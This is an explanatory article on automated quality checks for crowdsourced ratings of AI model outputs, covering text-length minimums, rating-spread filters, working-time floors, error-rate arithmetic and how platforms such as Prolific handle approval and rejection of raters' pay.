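# Automated quality control for crowdsourced ratings of model outputs: length checks, rating-variance filters and payment approval

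## How ratings are bought, screened and paid for

Researchers and companies often judge AI models by asking people to rate the models' outputs, such as answers to questions, summaries, videos and cleaned-up speech. Many of these ratings come from crowdwork. A requester (the person or organisation that wants the ratings) posts a task on an online platform, and raters who have signed up there complete it for a fee. Each completed task is a submission.

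Requesters seldom see raters at work, and some raters answer without attending to the content, which survey researchers call careless responding. Reading every submission by hand is slow, so requesters write rules that a computer can apply to all of them. A rule might require that a written answer reach a minimum length, that the scores not all be the same, or that the work have taken a plausible amount of time. Some requesters use the results only to clean their data, while others also use them to decide whom to pay.

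### One submission, step by step

Take an invented task. The rater opens a page with a question and five answers to it, each from a different model, reads them, scores each from 1 to 5, writes a sentence or two of explanation and presses the submit button. The task page has logged the start and finish times. A script then computes three numbers, compares each with a threshold and returns a verdict:

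```
for each submission:
    text_length   = number of characters in the written reason
    rating_spread = standard deviation of the five scores
    working_time  = finish time - start time

    flags = empty list
    if text_length   < 50 characters:  add "short text" to flags
    if rating_spread < 0.5:            add "low spread" to flags
    if working_time  < 120 seconds:    add "too fast"   to flags

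    if flags is empty:  verdict = "pass"
    else:               verdict = "flagged", with the list of flags
```

Suppose the rater gave scores of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, wrote 140 characters and took six minutes. The length and time pass their thresholds, but the script flags the submission for low spread because the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, is 0.4. All three numbers would be the same whether the rater barely looked at the answers or accurately judged four to be good and one slightly weaker.

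Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied how well large language models handle ordinary work tasks. They used Prolific, an online platform for recruiting paid research participants, to find people with experience in the relevant occupation. Each participant scored five model responses from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. The team excluded the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one of four attention checks. It also excluded people whose scores barely varied, who spent very little time on the survey pages, who gave implausible estimates of how long the work task would take, or who contradicted themselves. The team discarded about 43% of the data it first collected and gathered replacements. At that rate, a requester needs about 175 submissions for every 100 it keeps.

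### What a requester can do with a flag

A flag from the script has no effect until the requester uses it to decide on the rater's pay, a bonus, the use of the data, or the rater's admission to later tasks. The same flag can inform all four decisions, but a mistake causes different harm in each.

On Prolific, a requester either approves a submission, which releases the fee, or rejects it, which withholds the fee and counts against the rater. Prolific tells requesters to pay anyone who completed the study and provided data unless the submission meets specific criteria for rejection. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, the platform automatically approves submissions that the requester has not reviewed within 21 days, and it removes participants who collect too many rejections.

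A requester can use a script to make these decisions without reading the submissions. When raters finish, the survey software sends them back to Prolific with a completion code. A requester can set up several codes for one study. The examples in Prolific's *Custom completion codes* include separate codes for people who completed the survey successfully, failed an attention check or earned a bonus. According to Prolific's *Reviewing submissions and rewards*, a code can trigger approval immediately or hold the submission for manual review. The requester can also approve or reject submissions later by sending commands to Prolific's servers. Prolific's *Automate everything with our API* advertises this as a way to remove unsuitable submissions "without any human intervention". Prolific's *Approve or reject a submission* warns that a requester cannot restore a submission's earlier status after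 changing it.

A bonus is pay on top of the base rate for submissions that meet a stated condition. A rater who misses a bonus because of a faulty flag still receives the base rate and keeps a clean record. The error therefore harms the rater less than a wrongful rejection would, although the threshold still affects their pay.

Exclusion means leaving a submission out of the analysis, whether or not the requester paid for it. Where a participant has clearly made some effort but the data are poor, Prolific recommends approving the submission and then excluding it. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes software for rating speech quality that also separates payment from exclusion. Its script accepts a submission if the rater played every audio clip to the end, passed a test for wearing both earphones and correctly answered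 a trapping question, which anybody who is listening should get right. The script includes the ratings in the averages only if, in addition, the rater's surroundings were quiet enough to hear differences, the rater gave a clip of known quality the right score, and there is "enough variance in the ratings". A rater who gives flat scores can therefore be paid even though the ratings are left out. The requester can also revisit an exclusion by running the analysis with and without the doubtful submissions, and no rater loses pay if the exclusion rule turns out to be bad.

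The last decision is who may take on future tasks. Mertens and colleagues relied on past requesters' judgments, admitting only people with a platform approval rating of at least 75%. Requesters can also act on their own observations. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for testing methods that evaluate AI-generated long videos, flagged raters who repeatedly finished far too quickly, disagreed with everyone else on easy cases or gave very low scores where most people gave high ones. Its team manually reviewed those who showed several of these signs, and had barred 227 raters from further tasks by the time it finished collecting ratings.

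Requesters on Prolific seem to reject few submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 712,930 submissions by 408 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Of the submissions made without ChatGPT's help that requesters had either approved or rejected, 99.7% were approved. The studies were of every kind, perhaps few of them about rating AI models, and all 408 people used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figure also excludes unpaid submissions that participants withdrew, sometimes at the requester's suggestion. Even so, the rejection rate is so far below the 43% that Mertens and colleagues discarded that it suggests one can infer little about exclusion from payment records.

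### How often a flag is wrong

Three numbers describe how well a check separates careless submissions from careful ones. Sensitivity is the share of careless submissions that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of careful submissions that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are careless.

Imagine 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are careless. A check flags 30% of the careless ones and 8% of the careful ones.

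| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Careful | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| Total | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 30% and the false positive rate is 8%. Only 30 of the 102 flagged submissions are careless, a precision of 29%. Careful submissions outnumber careless ones nine to one, so 8% of the careful submissions is more than 30% of the careless ones.

If a requester rejected all 102 flagged submissions, they would refuse to pay for 72 careful ones. Excluding all 102 from the data would discard the same 72 and leave 70 careless submissions among the remaining 898, reducing the careless share only from 10% to 7.8%. The requester could read all 102 in an afternoon before deciding which to reject or exclude.

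Precision depends on the pool as well as on the check. If p is the share of careless submissions, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

The same check's precision rises to 71% in a pool where 40% of submissions are careless, and drops to 7% in a pool where 2% are. A threshold that works well on a platform with many careless raters can therefore flag mostly careful work on a platform with few.

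Combining checks also changes these figures. Suppose a requester adds a second check with the same error rates, and the two err independently. Flagging any submission that fails either check catches 51 of the 100 careless ones but also about 138 careful ones, and precision falls to 27%. Flagging only those that fail both catches 9 careless and about 6 careful ones, which raises precision to roughly 60%. Requiring several signs before barring someone, as *SLVMEval* did, therefore bars fewer careful raters but misses most careless ones. Real checks are seldom independent, since a person who rushes will often write little as well, so the actual figures will differ.

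In practice, a requester sees only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the other two rows, someone has to identify the careless submissions by other means, and much of the disagreement about these checks stems from how researchers have tried to do that.

### Reliable ratings and valid ones

Catching careless submissions matters only to the extent that it makes ratings more reliable or more valid. Reliability is how consistent the ratings would be across raters and occasions, and validity is how well they measure the intended quality. If every rater prefers longer answers regardless of content, the ratings will be reliable but a poor guide to which answers are correct.

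Naderi and Cutler tested their speech software for validity and reliability. For validity, they had crowdworkers rate 200 speech files that listeners in a laboratory had already rated under standard conditions. The average scores for the 50 types of distortion correlated at 0.954 with the laboratory's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For reliability, they ran another test on five separate days with new raters each day, and the average scores from different days correlated at 0.994. That test compared only the outputs of four noise-removal models and the untreated recordings, five items in all. Both correlations use averages over many people, which partly cancel out individual carelessness, so they are weak evidence of whether any one submission was rightly flagged.

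### The market in late 2026

Most of the older evidence on screening comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject outstanding work, after which the platform approved whatever was left. Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, though TechSpot (2026) reported that the service had been losing ground to newer competitors and AI-based platforms.

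Mechanical Turk let requesters tie payment to an automatic check of workers' answers. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Assignment Review Policies* describes a policy under which a requester could supply the right answers to some questions in advance, then set one score at which the system would approve a submission and another below which it would reject it. Workers had long complained about how requesters used their power to refuse payment. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the platform and an organiser there, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems workers faced.

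Requesters can still use Prolific or a managed pool, in which a data-labelling company organises the raters and the checking. Prolific had about 102,000 active participants in the United States, 53,500 in Britain and 12,800 in Canada when Sehgal and colleagues compared their survey sample with the pool. Appen, which runs managed pools, can send finished work to a second set of people. Its *Guide to: Advanced Options and Quality Assurance Classes* describes a setting that lets these reviewers edit the original answers and gives the requester an acceptance rate. Error rates measured on Mechanical Turk may not carry over to Prolific or managed pools, because the share of careless submissions, on which the precision formula depends, may be quite different.

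It is hard to say how common screening is overall. The best recent count comes from *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a full reading of 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In each paper, people had judged longer texts written by models. Only 6% of the papers described filtering the data, for example by using attention checks or removing outliers, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, including training sessions and pilot studies.

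Actual practice may well be better than that, because the coders could credit only what a paper reported, and they recorded "no" and "not mentioned" as the same answer. If a paper described several human evaluations, they coded only the first, so filtering in a later one did not count. They coded limits on who could take part as a separate item, and 14% of papers reported such limits.

The review is also broader than crowdwork. About 65% of the papers named no recruitment platform, and the median number of raters was three among papers that reported it. Of the papers that described their raters, half used domain experts and 31% used students. A researcher who has trained three colleagues has little use for a script that flags short answers. Mei and colleagues' evidence shows only that researchers rarely report quality control, although they head the finding with the claim that it is "rarely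 employed".

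## Length checks on written answers

Many rating tasks ask for written answers as well as scores. A length check, the simplest automatic test of these answers, flags any that are shorter than a set minimum. The requester has to choose the unit of length, when to count and which text to check.

Length checks usually count characters or words. Counting words by the spaces between them doesn't work for languages such as Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. Raters can also inflate either count by repeating themselves. For example, typing "good" twelve times, separated by spaces, produces twelve words and 59 characters. Counting only distinct words gives the same text a length of one.

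A form can enforce the minimum by keeping the submit button inactive until the text is long enough. Raters then know about the rule and can add to a short answer, so nobody loses pay over it. But every submission then meets the minimum, so length can no longer help the requester tell raters apart. Checking length after submission preserves the differences but flags raters who had no chance to write more. Some requesters state a minimum in the instructions without enforcing it. A short answer then shows that the rater missed or ignored an instruction, which is better evidence of carelessness than breaking an unannounced rule.

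Length checks usually apply to the reasons raters give for their ratings. In some tasks, though, the rater chats with a model before scoring its replies, and the requester may check the length of the rater's messages. A minimum length for these messages changes which requests the model receives. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) lists "Help me talk to my mom." among its examples of everyday chatbot requests. A 50-character minimum would exclude this 23-character message, and the ratings would cover only how models handle longer requests. Checking the length of the whole conversation is a better way to catch raters who barely used the chatbot, since a sensible follow-up can be as short as "Why?".

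### Why short text might mean little care

The argument for a length check is that careful raters have something to say about the outputs and need at least a certain number of words to say it, so a rater who wrote fewer was probably not careful.

The premises show only that careful raters will seldom fall below the threshold, so the false positive rate should be low. The check will catch few careless raters unless they tend to write less than careful ones, which needs separate evidence.

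Suppose raters score five answers to a request for a short history of the Eiffel Tower, and answer C gets the opening date wrong. Four of them write these reasons:

| Written reason | Characters | 50-character minimum | Complete sentences | Refers to something in these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer C gives 1898; the tower opened 1889." | 43 | Fails | Yes | Yes |
| "I read all of the answers carefully and chose these scores because some were clear, detailed and helpful while others were less so." | 131 | Passes | Yes | No |
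| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1898 for the World's Fair and stands about 330 metres tall." (pasted from answer C) | 86 | Passes | Yes | Yes, but gives no judgment |
| "C wrong year. Others good, A most clear." | 40 | Fails | No | Yes |

The length check flags the two raters who clearly spotted the error. The second reason would fit almost any set of outputs. The third reason is ambiguous, because the rater may have pasted the sentence to point out the wrong date or may have copied the first line they saw.

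The first premise fails when a careful rater has nothing to cite. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to paste in an excerpt supporting each judgment. An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the useful part might be elsewhere on the page. Some raters of irrelevant pages wrote "N/A". Raters of model outputs face a similar difficulty when two answers seem equally good or an answer has no fault worth mentioning.

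Good explanations can be quite short. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to explain how an unlikely ending could follow from a short story. They set a maximum of three sentences and no minimum, and the explanations averaged about 23 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 50-word minimum would have blocked most of them, even though the writers had passed a qualification test that the researchers graded by hand. But answers can also be too short. When Kutlu and colleagues gave no guidance on length in their pilot studies, the excerpts tended to be too terse to reveal the rater's thinking, so the researchers asked for two or three sentences.

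Careful people also write less in a second language. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings in five languages, and 66% of their comparisons are not in English. But they asked for all written reasons in English, so that managers at the company supplying the raters could check them. A minimum length in such a task would partly measure how well people write English.

Careless raters' behavior is harder to characterize. Some leave the box nearly empty, but others may pad their text or paste in a chatbot's, especially if their pay depends on length. In an early report cited by Kutlu and colleagues, Alonso (2009) found that requiring written feedback led many workers to submit unhelpful text that was difficult to remove automatically, and made the feedback optional.

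### Checks on form, relevance and specificity

A rater's written reason can be long without being grammatical, relevant or specific. It is grammatical if it consists of real words in proper sentences, relevant if it is about the task, and specific if it applies to the outputs being rated and would not fit others equally well. Each property needs its own check, and the most important ones are the hardest to automate.

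Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, checked form while collecting 50,000 short restaurant descriptions for a competition called the E2E challenge. Each crowdworker saw a few facts about a restaurant, as a list or a picture, and put them into words. Before accepting the text, the web page tested whether it used only permitted letters, numbers and punctuation, whether it was long enough, and whether the worker had already submitted the same text. The minimum length depended on the facts:

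minimum length = characters in the list of facts − 10 × number of facts

The formula subtracts ten characters per fact, roughly the length of a label and its two brackets, which leaves approximately the length of the facts themselves. For example, the three entries in name[The Wrestlers], priceRange[cheap], customerRating[1 of 5] total 58 characters, ignoring the separators, so the minimum is 28. The dataset's 77-character description of this restaurant passes easily: "The Wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't rated highly by customers."

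A minimum length that rises with the amount there is to say is better than a fixed minimum. A similar rule would be hard to write for the reasons raters give, since a requester does not know in advance how many points a careful rater will want to make. Dušek and colleagues report that the three tests caught every bad submission in a small number of trial tasks that they checked by hand. That small sample gives an estimate of the tests' sensitivity but does not show how many good texts they blocked.

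A worker could pass all three by mashing the keyboard for long enough. A gibberish detector is meant to catch this. Appen's *Text Utterance Collection Smart Validators* describes one that looks only at pairs of neighbouring characters:

1. The software reads a large amount of English and counts how often each character follows each other character. The word "open" adds one to the counts for o-p, p-e and e-n.
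2. It turns the counts into probabilities. For each character, it now has the chance that the next one will be any of the 26 letters or a space.
3. Given a new text, it looks up the probability of every neighbouring pair and multiplies them together.
4. It labels the text as gibberish if the result does not exceed a threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that "h" follows "t" 30% of the time and "e" follows "h" 40% of the time. The word "the" then scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If each pair in "tqx" has a probability of 0.0001, that string scores 0.00000001. Each additional pair lowers the score, so a long, sensible sentence would also score close to zero. A detector therefore has to correct for length, for instance by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is about 0.35 for "the" and 0.0001 for "tqx". Appen's default threshold of 0.50 presumably applies to a score corrected in some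 such way.

Appen recommends a fairly low threshold because it considers losing good text worse than letting some gibberish through. Unusual brand names such as "issuu" can trigger the detector, which also rejects texts that mix sensible writing with random letters. Real words in a meaningless order will often pass, as will the generic reason about the Eiffel Tower answers.

A duplicate check is more likely to catch generic reasons, because a careless rater can reuse them in every submission. Appen's version compares submissions with one another and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical texts. In one of Appen's examples, replacing three words in a sentence about the stars lowers the score to 0.73, so a threshold of 0.70 would catch the copy but 0.90 would miss it. Careful raters also repeat themselves if they keep finding the same fault.

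Zhao and colleagues used language models to check relevance. For each explanation, GPT-2 estimated the probability of the story's ending given both the opening and the explanation, and then given the explanation alone. If including the opening changed the probability too little, the explanation probably had little to do with the opening. They used GPT-3 to look for contradictions between the explanation and the opening. They also read five randomly chosen explanations from individual workers, and dropped 22 workers who had more than two poor ones.

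A similar comparison could test how specific a rater's reasons are. A language model would score how well a reason fits the outputs the rater saw and how well it fits outputs from other submissions. The generic Eiffel Tower reason should score about equally well on both, while the reason naming the wrong date should fit only the outputs the rater saw. A requester would have to try the test on hand-labelled reasons before relying on it. The test would miss raters who had a chatbot write their reasons, since a chatbot can cite details from the outputs without the rater reading them.

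### What a written reason adds to ratings

Asking raters for a reason may improve their ratings even if nobody checks the text. Kutlu and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with 700 web pages. In one version, raters only rated each page on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In another, they also had to paste two or three sentences from the page to support their choice. Five people rated each page in each version and were paid 5 cents per judgment. The researchers did not screen the raters. They compared the ratings with existing expert judgments, reducing both to relevant or not relevant.

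| | Rating only | Rating with pasted excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single rater | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 84% | 92% |
| Average time, experienced raters | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The accuracy figures were calculated without using the content of the excerpts, so the improvement came from asking raters to provide them. Raters have to look at the page to find a supporting passage, which may fully explain the improvement. But raters also chose which tasks to take, and people hoping for quick money may have avoided the version that looked like more work for the same pay. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that experienced raters did a similar share of the work in both versions, which rules out a difference in experience between the groups but not a difference in motivation. A requester on an open platform would benefit in either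 case, but one with a fixed panel of raters would benefit only if the request changed how people worked.

The two seconds of extra time applies to raters who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the raters and produced about half of the judgments. Newcomers needed longer to get used to pasting excerpts, so a small job with many first-time raters would take more extra time than the table shows.

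The evidence for free-text reasons is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017), in which asking for written justifications did not by itself raise accuracy. They also cite Drapeau and colleagues (2016), who had workers justify an answer and then reconsider it after reading an argument for the opposite one. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on additional raters improved it more. The 15-point gain for single raters is therefore weak evidence of what a requester would get from a comment box with a minimum length.

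Another advantage of excerpts is that a script can search for them in the original page and compare them across raters. Kutlu and colleagues raised the accuracy of five raters from 92% to 96% by discarding ratings whose excerpts were unlike anyone else's. But in a follow-up study, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy.

Reading the raters' reasons can also expose mistakes that a length check would miss. One rater marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted in an excerpt about rescue dogs in need of homes. A second worker, who saw both the rating and the excerpt, corrected what was probably a slip. Ratings were right 85% of the time after one such review, compared with 80% for a rater alone.

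Zhang and colleagues relied on human readers to check written answers in a much larger project, the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons of chatbot responses by 3,603 people in five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. During training, these raters explained every choice, and auditors graded the explanations from a sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. Raters worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main task only when at least 85% of its graded explanations were of medium or high quality.

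In the main task, Zhang and colleagues asked for a reason on 28% of annotations and audited the reasons similarly. They removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have used AI tools. Across all quality and performance checks, they removed more than 350 people. In the released dataset, 44% of comparisons come with an explanation. Asking for reasons only some of the time means less to write and read, and still gives auditors several examples from most raters. The audits were quality control, not an experiment, so they cannot show how much the reasons improved the choices.

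### Does poor writing go with careless rating?

The best evidence comes from a survey rather than a study of model outputs. For *The quality of data collected online*, Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (2020) recruited 394 people through FigureEight, a crowdsourcing platform that later became part of Appen. The survey first asked what had caused a bad experience with an online shop and how it had affected the person's shopping habits. Participants were told to answer in complete sentences and write at least 50 words. They then filled in several pages of rating scales. Everyone received $0.60, regardless of what they wrote.

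One researcher graded every answer by hand. An answer was insufficient if it was meaningless, off topic or plainly pasted from elsewhere, or if it missed the 50-word minimum by more than a few words. The researcher graded the remaining answers on whether they used complete sentences and how fully they addressed the two questions. In all, 100 people (25%) wrote insufficient answers.

The grades correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.26) with seven other signs of carelessness, including inconsistent ratings, long runs of the same rating and people's own admissions. The highest correlation was with a planted statement in a personality questionnaire, "Did not read this statement", which no attentive person should agree with. Given how many people failed each measure, a correlation of 0.26 means that about 42 of the 100 people with insufficient answers also failed the planted statement, compared with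 about 50 (17%) of the other 294.

If we treat raters who failed the planted statement as careless, the grade has a sensitivity of about 46% and a false positive rate of about 19%. The grade is somewhat informative, but more than half of the raters it flagged had passed the planted statement, so rejecting everyone it flagged would be hard to justify.

These figures might understate the link. A single planted statement is a rough guide to carelessness, and people wrote their answers first, so some may have started carefully and tired before they reached the rating scales. Brühlmann and colleagues suggest that carelessness depends heavily on the task. If so, a requester checking for careful ratings should look mainly at the ratings themselves. The figures also describe quality graded by hand, and length was only part of that grade, so a script that counted words might do worse.

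Brühlmann and colleagues also used a statistical model to group people by eight signals, including the quality of their written answers. The model placed 46% of the sample in a careless group, which contained all 100 people whose answers were graded insufficient. This does not independently confirm the grades, because they helped define the group. In an experiment within the survey, each person rated the trustworthiness of one of two versions of a shop's website. Excluding the careless group increased the difference between the versions from 0.57 to 0.80 standard deviations. This suggests the excluded ratings were noisier, but the model combined all eight signals, so writing quality may have contributed little.

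No published study appears to have tested whether the length of a rater's reason predicts the accuracy of their ratings of model outputs. The nearest comparison is *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020), which grouped forecasters by their behaviour on a website and compared the reasons they gave for their forecasts. The group it identified as low quality wrote the shortest reasons on average, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p ≈ 0.088). The groups made spelling mistakes at similar rates.

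Two studies of people judging whether public statements were true examined whether raters copied their written reasons, rather than how long those reasons were. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), raters judged statements about COVID-19, chose a web page as evidence and justified their verdict. They had copied text from the chosen page in 54% of the justifications. Judgments with copied text were, if anything, slightly more accurate, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes the same small pattern in a later study. A rule against pasted text could therefore flag raters who had consulted the evidence, unless it distinguishes between passages copied from the material under review and text that a rater pastes into every submission.

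A requester could test whether text length predicts accuracy using data that many projects already have. The data would need to include written reasons, collected through a form with no minimum length, and some items with known correct ratings. Comparing raters' accuracy on those items at different text lengths would give the length check's sensitivity and false positive rate for that task and show whether any threshold was worth using.

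## Minimum working times

Raters need time to read the outputs. Most task pages record when each rater starts and finishes, so a requester can check working time without asking for anything extra. An absolute floor flags any submission that took less than a fixed time, such as 60 seconds. A relative cutoff flags the fastest submissions, such as the quickest 10%. A forced delay keeps the submit button inactive until a set time has passed.

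### Floors based on reading speed

Suppose a rater has to score five outputs of 200 words each. At 250 words a minute, roughly the pace of an adult reading silently, the 1,000 words take four minutes:

minimum time = total words ÷ reading speed

A rater who submits after 60 seconds has had time to read about a quarter of the text, so the scores cannot be based on a full reading. A rater who submits after six minutes may have read everything and spent two minutes choosing scores, or may have spent five minutes answering messages, so the longer time does not show that the rater read the whole text.

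The speed in the formula should be that of a fast reader, because many careful raters read faster than average. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a study in which seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, with about 1,000 words per pair. One student, apparently a careful and fast reader, had a median time of 108 seconds per pair, which means reading more than 550 words a minute even if the six judgments took no time. The slowest student's median was 418 seconds. A four-minute floor would have flagged more than half of the fast student's work.

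The researchers kept these ratings, noting that the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and that leaving the student out changed the results by no more than 1.9 percentage points. The second reason is weak. Together, the seven students preferred the story from the newer, "reasoning" type of model 55.2% of the time. If one of them had chosen at random, and so preferred it about 50% of the time, removing that student would have changed the overall figure by only 0.9 points. The students also agreed so little with one another that a careless rater would not have stood out. The fast student may well have read every story, but the ratings can't confirm it.

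Some minimum times are shorter than a worker would plausibly need to read the task. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge from a tweet and its photos how long the writer would stay in a city, and required at least five seconds per task. One of their example tweets, about a kayaking trip, has 30 words and would take about seven seconds to read at 250 words a minute, not counting time to look at the photo. A five-second minimum will flag few careful workers, but it will also pass anyone who clicks at random after six seconds. The team discarded about 30% of its annotations, but it also filtered by approval rate and agreement between workers, so we can't tell from that figure how many the time minimum caught.

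A minimum working time can also be too high. When Dušek and colleagues collected their restaurant descriptions, they used a standard platform setting that removed workers from the job if they spent less than 20 seconds on a page. They also expected a page to take about 20 seconds. A minimum set at the expected time will remove many honest workers who are slightly quicker than the requester guessed.

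### Cutting the fastest raters

A relative cut flags a fixed share of submissions, those with the shortest working times, so the requester doesn't have to guess a reading speed. If a task is harder than it looks, everybody slows down and the threshold rises. But the cut flags the same share however many submissions are careless.

A time cutoff that flags the fastest 100 of 1,000 submissions will flag at least 80 careful ones if only 20 are careless, and will miss at least 300 careless ones if 400 are. These minimums assume that every careless rater is faster than every careful one.

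The team behind *SLVMEval*, the video benchmark, used a relative cut as one sign among several. Its raters compared a long video with a deliberately damaged copy and then judged whether the damage was clearly visible. The team looked for three patterns:

- The worker's times were extremely short for the length of the videos, for example consistently among the fastest 10% for that type of task.
- The worker repeatedly contradicted a clear majority, for example by answering that the damage had failed when four of the five workers said it had clearly succeeded.
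- The worker was right no more than 20% of the time, over many assignments, on tasks where most people were right about 80% of the time or more.

Requiring the pattern to repeat protects people who were quick once by luck. If speed varied at random from task to task, a worker would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the fastest 10% three times in a row. People who simply read or watch quickly will be fast every time, but requiring more than one warning sign can protect them.

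The 20% accuracy threshold is oddly low. If it applies to the choice between two videos, a worker who clicked at random would be right about half the time and would easily pass. A worker who scores below 20% has more likely misunderstood the question than clicked at random. Requesters would have to identify random clickers by their speed and their disagreement with other workers.

The team barred 227 of the 736 workers who took part (31%). People made the final decisions after looking at several signs, so this figure does not show how often the speed cutoff was wrong.

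### Delays before submitting

Like a form that blocks short text, a forced delay costs nobody their pay but hides who would have rushed.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used a 20-second delay to make Mechanical Turk workers read more thoroughly. The workers saw a question with two model-written answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each answer had about 50 or 100 words, and some contained planted mistakes. Two 100-word answers take 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so the delay covered less than half of that time. Twenty experts did some of the same comparisons without any reported time pressure and spent about two minutes on each.

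The workers still missed many of the planted mistakes. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected score. Counting a tie as half a win, a correct long answer would be expected to score 59% against one with several major factual errors under the workers' ratings, and 83% under the experts'. Workers and experts agreed on individual comparisons barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed no better with GPT-4 (0.09), so the low agreement is probably due partly to how hard the comparisons were.

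Everyone on the platform version of the task faced the 20-second delay, so the study cannot show whether it helped. The delay was not enough to produce careful fact-checking, even from workers who had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%.

A longer minimum time would give workers more time to read, but they can spend it on something else. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers, and 41.5% said they do other things until a required minimum time is up.

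Requesters can instead lock the button until the rater has opened or played the relevant material. *SLVMEval* locked the buttons for judging the damage until the worker had moved the video to the damaged section and clicked to confirm that they had checked it. Workers could jump straight to that section, which is sensible because the full videos average 19 minutes. This kind of lock works only if the requester knows in advance which part matters. In a text task, a page could require the rater to open every answer and scroll to its end, but scrolling takes a second and shows only that the text was on the screen.

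### Recorded time and time spent working

A platform's clock usually runs from the moment a rater accepts a task until they submit it. It keeps running while the rater eats lunch, and it runs for every task they have open. Suppose a rater opens four tasks at once, does them one after another, and comes back for a fifth in the afternoon:

| Task | Opened | Submitted | Recorded time | Time since previous submission |
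|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00:00 | 9:00:25 | 25 seconds | none |
| 2 | 9:00:00 | 9:00:45 | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 9:00:00 | 9:01:10 | 70 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 9:00:00 | 9:01:30 | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 13:00:00 | 13:00:30 | 30 seconds | about 4 hours |

The recorded times for the first four tasks average 57.5 seconds, but the rater spent an average of 22.5 seconds on each. A 40-second minimum would flag tasks 1 and 5 and pass the other three, even though the rater spent at least as long on each flagged task as on any that passed. Taking the smaller of the last two columns corrects the times, giving 20 or 25 seconds for each morning task and 30 seconds for the afternoon task.

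Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that this problem was common. They had workers rate short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability. Because they doubted the working times the platform reported, they reconstructed each worker's times from the gaps between consecutive submissions. One worker's recorded average was 360 seconds per story, but the reconstructed average was 22 seconds and the median 13, about a quarter of the time taken by the fastest of three English teachers who did the same task.

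The reconstruction can make a careful worker look too fast. Someone might fill in ten tasks in ten browser tabs over ten minutes, then submit them all within half a minute. Nine of the ten gaps would be about three seconds, and so would the median, although each task took a minute. Karpinska and colleagues noticed that workers often submitted in such bursts and treated the gap before a burst as waiting, but some of it could have been work. For the worker discussed earlier, even the average of 22 seconds is too short to read the longest stories, which had 150 words and take 36 seconds at 250 words a minute.

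Karpinska and colleagues then removed everyone whose median time was below 40 seconds. This threshold leaves only about four seconds to rate a 150-word story after reading it, so they reasonably called it a low bar. The filter still removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Requiring workers to have at least a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely helped, since the filter still removed 35% of the ratings.

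The reported effect on average ratings comes from one of three days on which the same task was run with new workers. All the stories were by human writers.

| Average rating | All workers | Median of 40 seconds or more | English teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 | 4.04 | 4.50 |
| Coherence | 3.92 | 4.33 | 4.38 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.82 |
| Likability | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.69 |

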